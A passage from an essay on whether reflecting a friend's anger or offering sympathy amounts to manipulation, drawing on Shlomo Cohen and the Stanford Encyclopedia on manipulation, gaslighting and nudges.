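A friend can offer comfort before anyone has established the facts. The man is suffering whether or not his colleague took the idea, and a good friend wouldn't withhold sympathy until he had seen the evidence. The man may want company for the evening, not an opinion about her, and intend to think about the rest tomorrow.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by means other than reasons so that people can get along. But he thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of social life depends on such influence. Most people use the word more critically, but Cohen is surely right that we shouldn't object to an ordinary kindness just because it works without giving reasons.

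Doubt can also do harm. If the colleague did steal the idea and everyone the man tells asks whether he is sure, he may stop trusting a judgement that was correct. Gaslighting is an extreme case, in which someone deliberately makes a person doubt her own judgement to control her. A sceptical listener is also not automatically more informative than a sympathetic one. A system that asked "Are you sure she took it?" 95 per cent of the time, whatever had happened, would give him as little evidence as one that always reflected his anger.

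Sometimes it may be right to keep someone angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation may be justified on balance, though it would be better to help her without it. If the friend reflects her anger so that she remembers why she left, he may not need to manipulate her, because her anger fits what happened and he is directing her attention to the reasons for it.

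These are good reasons for reflecting people's feelings, but they don't justify letting someone mistake comfort for agreement. Any response could influence the man, and a friend can't control everything he reads into "You're furious", but the friend can avoid choosing those words in order to mislead him. The encyclopedia makes a similar point against defending "nudges", which are small changes in how people present choices, as unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door.

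A reflection can also help the man find out whether he is right. He knows things about the dispute that his friend doesn't, and anger may have kept him from considering them. Hearing "You're furious" gives him time to think. He may decide the word is too strong, and then remember that the colleague mentioned a similar project in March.
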